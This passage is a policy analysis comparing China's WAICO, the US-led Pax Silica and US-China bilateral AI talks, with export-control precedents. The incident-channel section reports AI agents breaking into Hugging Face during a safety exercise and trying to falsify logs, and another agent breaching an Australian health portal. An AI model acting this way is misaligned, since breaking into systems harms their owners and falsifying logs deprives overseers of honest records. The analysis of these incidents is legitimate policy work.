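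Formal commitments to the World AI Cooperation Organization took a year. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that no country had announced its membership before the signing ceremony. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed at the end of July. By November, Beijing counted 38 founding members.

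That is a respectable number for a new body, though many governments that came to Shanghai did not join. According to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to the conference where China celebrated the agreement.

### WAICO's charter, votes and money

The founding agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says its purpose is to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists its main functions as aligning technical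 standards, making AI systems work together, and supporting open-source software. Клерк.ру adds that WAICO will help members coordinate national strategies and run joint research and teaching.

In June 2026, Guey and colleagues found that WAICO had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no specified budget or voting rules. The agreement signed in July settled WAICO's legal status, but Beijing's announcement of the agreement does not include how members will vote or who will pay.

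How much control China has over the World AI Cooperation Organization will depend on the voting rules and on who provides the money and staff. If each member has one vote and the majority decides, the other members could outvote China. Under a consensus rule, any member, including China, could block a safety standard. If China provides most of the money and staff, it may have more influence than its single vote gives it, especially over members that joined for training and technology.

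China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China was the first to ratify and would now work to make the organisation operational. By 18 November the Russian prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had signed a decree accepting the agreement, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. According to Клерк.ру, both the decree and the agreement took effect on 26 November. If the agreement did take effect then, WAICO probably needed only a few ratifications to come into existence.

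WAICO's legal form is stronger than Pax Silica's, because governments have to ratify an agreement that creates a permanent institution. This doesn't make WAICO's commitments deeper, since a binding treaty can require very little of a state.

### How the two governments describe the coalitions

Washington presents Pax Silica as a group of trusted countries strengthening their supply chains, and has said it does not mean to isolate any country. An unnamed source told the Korea JoongAng Daily that the San Francisco Declaration contains no language singling out China. That may be literally true, but the American complaints about smuggling and "non-market policies" fit China better than almost any other country. The newspaper describes the pact as intended to shield AI technology from adversaries.

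Beijing describes the American approach more harshly. In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI. AP connects the speech to American restrictions on the technology China can buy. A month earlier, Zhao Haibing of China's main economic planning agency criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches", The Next Web reported.

China describes its organisation as open to all. *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, from Kenya's public broadcaster KBC, reports Xi's claim that WAICO answers the call of the Global South (the world's developing countries). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and that every nation needed a seat at the table. His presence gave the founding some respectability, though his remark about seats also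 applies to any organisation that most countries have not joined.

Basu notes that the US administration promised in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It published the plan a few days before Li's proposal, so the promise reflects a general suspicion of Chinese diplomacy, not a judgement on WAICO. Basu is suspicious of WAICO in particular because he expects China to use it to build agreement among a smaller group of states, then coordinate their positions at the UN.

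WAICO is formally more open than Pax Silica, since it has no values test and China has invited every country to join. But China also chose which countries to approach first. The Russian regional news site 72news.ru reports that Beijing invited 24 states to be founders, though more than 24 signed. On the evening of the ceremony, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Pakistani counterpart that China had set up WAICO with "like-minded" countries, according to 吳 in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*. Downing Street had also called its guests "like-minded" when it announced the Bletchley summit.

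### Which came first?

China proposed WAICO before Pax Silica began, so the proposal did not start as a response to it. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, nevertheless told AP that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica.

| Date | Event | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Founding of the Global Partnership on AI | Outside |
| May 2023 | Start of the G7's Hiroshima Process | Outside |
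| September 2023 | Britain confirms its Bletchley invitation | Invited |
| 17 October 2023 | The United States tightens its chip controls | Main target |
| 18 October 2023 | **Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative** | Leads |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signs |
| November 2024 | First meeting of the network of AI safety institutes | Outside |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Signs |
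| 26 July 2025 | **Li proposes WAICO** | Leads |
| December 2025 | Launch of Pax Silica | Outside |
| 16 July 2026 | **29 countries sign the WAICO agreement** | Leads |
| 15 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Outside |

China proposed WAICO about five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so Pax Silica can't have been the reason for the proposal. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) records that Xi was already promoting WAICO abroad in November 2025. China's 2023 initiative came two weeks before Bletchley, so it can't have been a reaction to what happened there. By then China expected to attend the summit but knew its role might be limited.

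Chen may still be right that Pax Silica affected what came later. It could have made Chinese officials hurry or persuaded undecided governments to sign. In June 2026, shortly before the second Pax Silica summit, Wang said that China was "accelerating" its preparations. But Li had announced WAICO at one year's Shanghai conference, and China may simply have wanted it ready for the next.

Older clubs are more likely to be the original cause. The Global Partnership and the Hiroshima Process both preceded Xi's initiative, and the network of safety institutes began work without China eight months before Li's proposal. Exclusion could therefore have played a part, but the order of events isn't enough to show that it did, because nearly everything China has done in AI diplomacy came after some Western club had formed.

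Some of the close timing is probably coincidental. Xi spoke one day after the United States tightened its chip controls, and Li spoke days after the American action plan came out. Governments don't usually write international initiatives or 13-point plans that quickly. China had much more time to respond to the earlier American chip controls of October 2022.

### Reaction or ambition?

China's record at the UN, where it is a full member, helps separate the two explanations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution sponsored by China that linked AI to development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also chair a UN group on AI capacity-building that, according to Basu, comprises 80 countries and UN entities. China thus promoted much the same agenda at the UN that WAICO has now. This is good evidence that Beijing would have sought followers even if every Western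 summit had welcomed it.

China's ambitions in technology diplomacy are also older than the AI clubs. Basu traces them to its unease in the 1990s with an internet governed largely on American terms. China at first had to accept those terms abroad while it controlled the internet at home, and it later gained influence by exporting networks and equipment. Now, he argues, it wants to shape the rules. By January 2025, six months before Li's proposal, China had opened a centre in Shanghai for AI cooperation among the BRICS countries.

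The grievance in this history is mostly about the content of the rules. Helping to negotiate rules doesn't guarantee that a government will like them, and a government may accept rules it had no part in writing. Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as "competitive regime creation", political scientists' term for dissatisfied states setting up a new institution to challenge existing ones. An invitation removes this kind of dissatisfaction only if it leads to different rules. China signed the Bletchley and Paris texts, but Li still proposed WAICO five months after Paris.

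These invitations may have come too late or offered too little. The smaller sessions at Bletchley and Seoul had gone ahead without China, and the safety institutes had formed a network that left it out. That may help explain why China created CnAISDA, its counterpart to the foreign institutes. But WAICO has a different purpose, which a place in a technical network would not have served.

China also gained an opportunity when the United States chose to leave some international bodies. The Trump administration cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy and began 2026 by withdrawing from several groups, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their digital defences. Governments that wanted such help had one fewer place to find it. The American withdrawal may therefore have helped WAICO more than the exclusion of China did, and inviting China to more meetings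 would not have changed that.

The chip controls are a more serious form of exclusion than a missing invitation because they limit what Chinese companies can build. Xi's complaints concern access to technology at least as much as access to meetings. If the controls are the main grievance, inviting China to a safety summit does not address it. The United States could ease it by relaxing the controls, but would give up some of its lead in computing power.

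On this evidence, China would probably have built something like WAICO even if it had not been excluded. Exclusion probably affected how Beijing promoted the organization, and perhaps how fast Beijing acted. A host deciding whether to invite China shouldn't treat WAICO as wholly a consequence of leaving China out.

### Why other countries joined

Governments may join a coalition for different reasons than its founder had for creating it. Even if Beijing's plans for WAICO did not depend on China's exclusion from the clubs, the clubs could have helped WAICO attract members by leaving so many governments with no other forum to join.

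Several of WAICO's founders had also taken part in other AI forums. Brazil and Indonesia participated in Bletchley, and France included Brazil in the discussions at Évian a month before Brazil signed the WAICO agreement. South Africa, which News.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* names among the founders, had signed the Paris statement. For these governments, WAICO was an additional forum rather than a substitute for one that had excluded them, though Sudan or Laos may have seen it differently.

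In Shanghai, Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training opportunities over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather tool that gives early warnings of dangerous conditions. These offers are attractive whether or not a country is invited to a G7 lunch. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said membership would help promote Russian products in foreign markets.

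Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed WAICO. The signatures two months later made that out of date, but they don't contradict his wider observation that these countries prefer to work with several powers and avoid taking sides in an ideological dispute.

### Countries with a foot in both camps

Kazakhstan is the clearest case of a country taking part in both coalitions. It joined Pax Silica in June, and its deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in July. The next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of AI. Kazakhstan also has a place on a new UN-backed commission of heads of state and technology executives.

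India belongs to Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but it is also a member of BRICS. The United Arab Emirates is in the same position. Neither country has had to leave BRICS to work with the United States on chips.

The two coalitions also divide older groupings. The table gives some of the members from each.

| Group | Joined Pax Silica | Signed the WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|
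| BRICS | India, United Arab Emirates | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, South Africa |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) | Philippines, Singapore | Brunei, Indonesia, Laos, Vietnam |
| Latin America | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Former Soviet states | Kazakhstan | Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |

The rivalry between Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has not put BRICS and ASEAN under the severe strain that Cold War blocs would have, mainly because the two coalitions offer different things. Pax Silica helps with minerals, chips and ports, while WAICO promises training and common standards. Governments can want all of these, and so far neither Washington nor Beijing has made them choose between the coalitions.

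That could change if the San Francisco signatories carry out their promises strictly. A country that helps to keep sensitive technology from "hostile actors" may have to show that its joint research with Chinese institutions doesn't transfer that technology. Kazakhstan was not among the first ten signatories, so it hasn't faced this problem yet. If Pax Silica starts to require signing for access to its projects, Kazakhstan might have to choose between the two memberships.

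Overlapping membership weakens the counter-coalition argument in one respect, because a state can join WAICO without rejecting rules made elsewhere. Brazil can follow a testing standard from the safety institutes' network and still attend WAICO meetings in Shanghai. The greater danger is that WAICO could write a conflicting standard for the same test and companies would choose whichever is easier to meet.

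### What each body does for AI safety

Pax Silica wasn't set up to make AI models safer. Its members have not agreed to test models before release, set limits on dangerous capabilities or report accidents to one another. The growth statement from the June summit instead encourages countries to adopt AI faster.

The San Francisco Declaration makes one promise that bears on safety, which is to protect sensitive technology. Its definition of that technology includes software and knowledge, which could cover the weights of a frontier model. If the ten signatories improve security at their companies and data centres, thieves will find it harder to steal a dangerous model and run it without safeguards. This holds even though the signatories' main motive is to protect a military and commercial advantage. Better security would not stop a developer from releasing its own model too early.

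WAICO mentions safety more often. Its agreement refers to safe AI, and the 2025 action plan includes "safety and controllability" among its principles. These are aims, but WAICO's listed functions don't include testing frontier models or responding to accidents. Guo said in November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

WAICO's work on technical standards could become useful for safety if members agreed on how to test a model or describe an incident. Support for open-source AI would spread both the benefits and the dangers of open-weight models, so the effect on safety would depend heavily on whether WAICO asked developers for the cautious testing that Z.AI and Concordia AI have proposed.

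In July 2026 a Chinese government research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and benchmarks for evaluating AI models, and it did so at a UN summit in Geneva rather than through WAICO. The institute may have preferred an audience that included Western companies, or WAICO may not have been ready.

Joining either coalition therefore requires little of a government, whether or not it worries about frontier AI. A Pax Silica member may have to tighten its export checks or protect its ports, and a WAICO member has to complete a ratification, but neither has to make a developer delay a release. WAICO has not yet undone much of what the clubs achieved, partly because it has barely started work and partly because the clubs have imposed few limits that it could undermine.

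## Talks between the United States and China alone

The United States and China have held bilateral talks on AI since May 2024. The two countries have most of the computing power behind frontier AI, so an agreement between only the two of them could cover most of it. If having fewer members were enough to make a forum agree on more, these talks should have produced more agreement than any summit.

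The invented example of five states gives a reason to doubt that the United States and China would achieve more by meeting alone. The leader and its rival produce 80 per cent of the risk, and the rival won't accept a depth above 2. An agreement between the two would have an effect of 2 × 80% = 1.6, less than the 2.0 that all five could achieve. Excluding the other three states wouldn't make the agreement deeper, because the rival sets the limit. To match the full group, the two would need to agree on a depth of 2.5. Two-party talks are therefore worthwhile if privacy makes the rivals willing to accept more, or if two governments can do something that a larger group can't, such as warn each other within hours.

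### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open AI talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Officials met for these talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

The meeting went badly. People who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

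Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) relays the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which is warmer but also mentions China's "firm stance" on American restrictions. China's co-chair, Yang Tao, ran the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, while both American co-chairs were technology officials. The Chinese government may have seen the meeting as mainly about its relations with the United States, although it also sent people from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator.

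Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima that November. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

The promise probably required neither side to give up much. At the time of the Geneva talks, 김 reported in *美·中 제네바서 첫 'AI 회담'…기술 위험성 대응 손잡는다* that the United States had announced such a policy in 2022 but China had not. The same article quotes Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, who called strict human control of nuclear weapons a low hurdle for an agreement on military AI. The Los Angeles Times described the promise as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the White House's wording is narrower. Under that wording, an AI system could still give a president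 a false warning of incoming missiles.

Still, both governments had said the same thing in public. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but he found them uninterested, and the talks lapsed.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The two governments became interested again in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. According to the Los Angeles Times, they quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. That month Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. The two governments agreed to such talks four months later. Each was willing to accept more because the danger looked greater, not because of the number of participants.

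The Beijing summit produced little on AI that both sides would confirm, since at first only China announced a dialogue. China's own statements were also inconsistent. Foreign Minister Wang Yi left AI off his list of fields in which the presidents wanted more exchanges, which ranged from military relations to tourism, according to People's Daily's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. summit and common understandings*.

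Xi's visit to Washington in September had a clearer result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' texts, which match almost clause for clause. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text has "SI" for the technology and "by November" for the next exchange, while the Chinese text has "AI" and "in November". Differences this small suggest that officials negotiated the wording together.

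The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new name. A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the American choice, according to ABC Color's *Canciller chino ve en la visita de Xi a Washington* (2026).

The leaders had described their aims differently. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi spoke of keeping its development under human control. A channel for warnings suits both positions because it doesn't require either country to slow down.

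### Shenzhen: one meeting, two accounts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the next meeting to include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Bucknall and colleagues consider this to be one of the harder areas for rivals to work on safely.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, so they can't have spent long on AI. When Bessent described the results on television the next day, he talked about military decisions.

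Reuters quoted him describing the agreement in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. These are different rules, since a drone that chose its own target in a battle already under way would break the first but might not break the third.

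The Chinese account is more general. According to Reuters' summary in The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI "always under human control". The summary does not mention military decisions. Chinese officials may think the general phrase covers weapons, or Bessent may have made a loose conversation sound like an agreement.

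The table compares what the two sides have said about each meeting.

| Meeting | Announced result on AI | How far the accounts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | China called it constructive; people who attended described dashed hopes |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Closely |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An AI dialogue | China announced it; the United States at first did not |
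| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Closely, apart from the name |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent reported it; China's summary is about human control in general |

The two governments' accounts also differ on subjects other than AI. After the May summit, the White House said the leaders had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and confirmed a shared goal of disarming North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that Chinese statements affirmed neither.

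The Shenzhen result is still the best evidence that the United States and China will accept more when they meet alone. In February 2026 both refused to support the A Coruña summit's principles on military AI, and nine months later they may have agreed on a principle of their own. The A Coruña principles were written down, but without an agreed text from Shenzhen, each government can decide later what the result meant.

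By early December 2026, neither government had announced that the incident channel was working. When the two governments announced plans for the channel, InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that they had not given a starting date, defined which incidents would justify using it, or said what information they would share. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. The issues already left for that meeting are mostly tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

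### When an AI agent breaks into another country's systems

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the two governments would likely need the channel if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. Agents have already done this within the United States. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to falsify logs to hide what they had done.

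If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and entered the network of a Chinese hospital group, several people would need to know within hours.

| Who | What they need to do | Who could tell them |
|---|---|---|
| The American developer | Stop the agent | The hospitals, through the two governments |
| The hospitals | Find out how it got in and what it changed | The developer, by the same route |
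| The Chinese government | Decide whether this is an American attack | The US government |
| Both leaders | Prevent retaliation, if the damage is grave | Their own officials |
| Other countries with the same software | Close the gap before the agent reaches them | Either government, or national computer emergency teams |

The UN dialogue meets too rarely to help, and the G7, the network of safety institutes and WAICO each leave out either the United States or China. Computer emergency teams can pass on technical details, but they can't speak for a president. Only a direct channel between Washington and Beijing could quickly deliver an official explanation to the Chinese government, so a two-member arrangement is best for this purpose.

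The channel would help only if somebody knew what to report. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. In the invented case, the hospitals would probably notice first, so the channel would have to let China ask whether the agent was American. An American official would then need the authority to get a quick answer from every large developer. Triolo says both governments would first need rules that require companies to report serious incidents at home.

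The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Triolo's example requires only unauthorised access. Kyle Chan, of Brookings, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. If an AI agent only copied the hospital's patient records, Triolo's threshold would require a warning, but Chan's might not. A low threshold would give officials practice on minor cases, but companies would have to reveal more of their failures to a rival. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would involve the two leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or equally critical infrastructure. One sensible design would set a low threshold for alerting technical staff and a much higher one for involving the presidents.

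Beijing might not believe Washington, because a government that had attacked the hospitals on purpose would also call it an accident. Logs might support the American explanation, but the Hugging Face agents tried to falsify theirs, and genuine logs could reveal how an advanced model works. Washington would be most credible if it warned Beijing before the hospitals noticed anything, since a deliberate attacker would rarely do so.

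Open-weight models fit this arrangement less well. If someone in a third country ran a Chinese model that broke into an American bank, Beijing might not know about it or be able to stop it. The government able to act would be that of the country where the computer was located, which is not part of the channel.

### What the other countries lose

Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally and a member of the safety institutes' network, but it would have received no warning through a channel between the United States and China. About 190 other UN members have no access to the channel either, and none of them helped decide what it should cover.

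In October, Wang Yi said the United States and China should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). At Geneva in 2024, however, China had said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The two positions are compatible if the two countries only prepare proposals for the UN, but other governments might have little left to negotiate once both powers backed a proposal.

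Two-party talks can also become the main purpose of a larger forum. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, Patrick (2026) cites sources who said that the United States had stripped the G20's agenda of substance and was treating the summit as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

American allies worry about being left out, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump's trip to Asia raised new questions among them about how close he has become to Xi and Vladimir Putin. Jonathan Eyal of RUSI said of the three leaders' statement on international courts, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Financial Express' *Nuclear risks, supply of petroleum* reports that smaller Asian and Pacific states had similar fears about the three-way meeting.

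On AI, US allies have the most to fear from a bargain over chips, though the danger is still only a possibility. Japan and the Netherlands limit their own sales of chipmaking machines to China, and their companies lose business as a result. If Trump relaxed American controls in return for a Chinese promise, those governments might learn about it only afterwards. But in November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department tightened controls by restricting Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips. Nine US partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before the restriction.

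Without a public text, other countries also can't check whether Chinese or American forces are following the Shenzhen agreement. Privacy may have made agreement easier, but the record of what the leaders agreed that their successors will have is three versions of a sentence from a television interview.

### Depending on two leaders

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Wang Yi had already called the pair's regular contact the "most valuable strategic asset" in the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Both remarks were meant to reassure, but Trump has only about two years left in office. The first AI dialogue did not survive the change from Biden to Trump, and nothing announced since would better protect the second from another change of president.

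An understanding with Trump doesn't necessarily bind his own departments. The economist Alicia García Herrero says in the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that divisions within his administration are driving the latest chip restrictions. In the week of the summit, China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate against those restrictions. A quarrel over chips can stop the two governments from discussing AI safety, as it largely did in Geneva, and no third government is there to keep the discussion going.

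This time the meeting went ahead anyway, which suggests the talks have become somewhat sturdier. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing sees the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the leaders. The incident channel may well outlast both men if named officials answer it every day. Until it opens, the arrangement depends mostly on the leaders' friendship.

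### Briefing allies and adding members

Supporters of two-party talks reply that the United States can brief its allies, China can brief its partners, and other countries can join once the two have agreed on terms. Scharre expected in 2024 that an agreement between the two on managing AI risks would help other countries follow. That view is reasonable where disagreement between the two powers is the main obstacle, as some participants in the UN's Geneva dialogue thought it was.

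When the United States and China negotiate rules, briefing other countries is a poor substitute for including them. An ally that hears about a threshold after the two powers have settled it can object, but reopening the agreement would be difficult, and countries allied with neither power might not get a briefing at all.

Briefing other countries about incidents could work nearly as well as making them members. If China warned Washington about a dangerous AI agent, American officials could alert Australia and Japan the same day, and China could do the same for its partners. However, Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. Strict secrecy would stop each government from forwarding a warning, but loosening it would make the other reluctant to send one. The two governments could keep the details of the model between themselves and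 share the signs of an attack that any network operator can look for. They could write this into the channel's rules before it opens, without giving any other country a vote.

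## Starting small and widening: precedents and combined designs

A club of allies, or the United States and China together, could agree on rules first and admit other countries later. Governments have tried this with weapons, trade and pollution. They have also tried including a rival from the start, and going ahead without the great powers. None of these regimes dealt with software that anyone can copy, so they are better evidence of how members behave than of which rules would work for AI.

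| Regime | Founders | How members decide | What happened as it widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | The United States and western European allies | Any member could block a change to the lists | Grew to 17 members, all American allies |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | Seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union | Consensus | 48 members by 2017; some made exceptions for their partners |
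| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Two dozen countries and the European Community | A two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits | Every UN member joined |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1995 | CoCom's members, Russia and others | Consensus on the lists, which each government applies itself | 42 members; Russia has blocked additions |
| Multilateral Agreement on Investment, 1995–1998 | Members of the OECD | Agreement of all | Talks collapsed before outsiders could join |
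| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Mostly small and medium-sized states | Negotiators could outvote objectors | 166 parties, then five withdrawals |
| Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, 2008–2012 | The EU, the United States, Japan and eight others | Agreement of all | Signed, but never took effect |

### Letting a former rival into a club of allies

The United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from communist states during the Cold War. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* records that CoCom had no treaty or charter, and that any member could veto a change to its lists of controlled goods. Members could tolerate the veto because they had a common adversary. Fifteen of the 17 belonged to NATO, and the other two, Australia and Japan, had their own alliances with the United States. But keeping rivals out did not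 guarantee that members would comply. In the 1980s, a Japanese company and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. In April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's trade in high technology, and CoCom closed a year later. Its members negotiated a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Russia was among the founders. To join, a state must make or export arms or related goods, control its exports effectively and follow international rules against the spread of weapons.

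The new members accepted looser rules than CoCom's. They agree on the control lists by consensus, but each government decides whether to follow them. One government can still keep an item off the common list, and Russia has done so several times since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024, for instance, the members failed to agree on controls for quantum computers. This seems to conflict with NTI's claim that the looser rules ended the veto over changes to the lists.

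The other members can't easily remove Russia. An analysis relayed by WorldECR (2024), a trade publication on export controls, points out that Russia would not vote for its own expulsion and has no wish to leave, because membership gives it status and a veto over proposals that could harm it. Russia can also keep applicants out. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) cites a Montenegrin government document saying that Russia has obstructed new members for some time. Montenegro is a disappointed applicant, but its complaint is consistent with the rest of Russia's conduct.

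Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) calls the EU's way around the veto "Wassenaar minus one". EU law lets the European Commission add items to the common EU list only to reflect international commitments that member states have accepted. In May 2025, the member states confirmed that, as Wassenaar participants, they had accepted commitments to control the blocked items, although Wassenaar had never adopted those controls. The Commission added quantum computers, powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to the list that September.

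In November 2026 the EU extended its export controls to some data-centre chips with performance scores as low as 1,600, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The 2025 rules covered chips with scores of at least 6,000. EU sanctions generally forbid selling anything on the control list to Russia, so Russia's veto did not protect its own chip supply.

But this workaround was slow. The EU-wide controls came more than three years after the invasion, and by then countries had begun adopting their own. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports the Commission's warning of an "incoherent patchwork", in which a buyer could take an item to an EU country that doesn't control it and export it from there.

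Wassenaar has also kept some of its value. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds that the export control regimes were still making small updates to their lists and that nobody had made a significant effort to dismantle the regimes. Countries that adopted controls on their own mostly chose items that members had already discussed at Wassenaar, so the meetings helped countries draft controls even when members couldn't reach a decision.

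The Australia Group covers chemical and biological materials. Unlike Wassenaar, it has never included Russia, so Russia can't veto its decisions. The group recently tightened its controls on machines that build DNA, lowering the threshold from chains longer than 1,500 bases to chains longer than 500. This one decision doesn't prove that Russia's absence mattered, and Wassenaar's members agreed on new controls for supersonic flight as late as 2022.

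Governments that want to bring China into an AI body should first agree on how they would carry on after a serious quarrel. Wassenaar's founders admitted Russia when relations were good and left themselves no practical way to suspend it. The EU's remedy works only for measures that a state can take alone. If China blocked a common standard, Britain could still test models at home, but an incident channel or mutual inspections would require China to keep taking part.

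### A rival among the founders

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian reactor and heavy water from the United States. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, then chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The seven founders of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group were Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany.

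American officials assumed that the Soviet Union should take part, but France was much harder to persuade. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it feared both being isolated and appearing to join a "cartel". The United States needed France because Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without it, so Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. As a result, the National Security Archive concludes, the group worked on a "lowest common denominator" basis.

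The main dispute was over full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities, including those that use no imported equipment. In 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union, though Cold War adversaries, jointly proposed making them a condition of sale. NonPro Archive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of British records, notes that most delegations supported the idea but France, Britain's ally, did not. The group stopped meeting in 1978 because of internal differences. It resumed in 1991, after the Gulf War revealed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme, and adopted full-scope safeguards in 1992.

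*A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) explains why the superpowers cooperated so well. Both wanted to stop other countries, including their own client states, from getting nuclear weapons, and they had an understanding to keep their wider quarrels out of the group. In the 1980s and early 1990s they shared intelligence to help end South Africa's weapons programme.

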